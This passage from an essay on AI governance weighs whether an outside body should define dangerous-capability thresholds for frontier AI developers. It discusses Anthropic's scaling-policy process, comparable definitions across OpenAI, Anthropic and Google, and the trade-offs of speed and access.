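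In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, calls for legislation on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and the speed of AI development. Anthropic's own policy acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment, and that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whose safety arguments are adequate. Until a third party takes on that role, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

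An outside body could make companies' results comparable by setting a common definition of each danger. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each define dangerous help with biological weapons in their own way, so a model that crosses one company's threshold might not cross another's. No company could change a common definition a week before an assessment. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might provide one, although the companies themselves would found it.

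The body would know less than the companies do. Anthropic's staff could see the company's internal data and still needed several attempts to define the research threshold. Access helps, but it doesn't remove the need for judgment. METR saw a great deal of private evidence for its November assessment and found much of it open to several plausible interpretations. A body without the company's forecasts could not have made the November determination, and companies might share fewer forecasts with an organisation that could delay a launch.

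A single body would also be slower to act. OpenAI went from early evidence to a Critical designation in two weeks, and most committees would take longer. A mistake by a single body could also affect every developer. With several frameworks, one company may notice a danger that the others have missed, as Google DeepMind did when it added harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion.

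These losses would be smaller if the outside body controlled only changes to thresholds and left the design of tests to the companies. The body could let a company tighten a threshold at once, but require it to publish whether each model it had already trained crossed the threshold under the old wording and under the new. Anthropic would then have reported whether its July models crossed the threshold under version 3.3 as well as version 3.4. A company could still weaken a rule before training its next model, but without knowing how that model would score.
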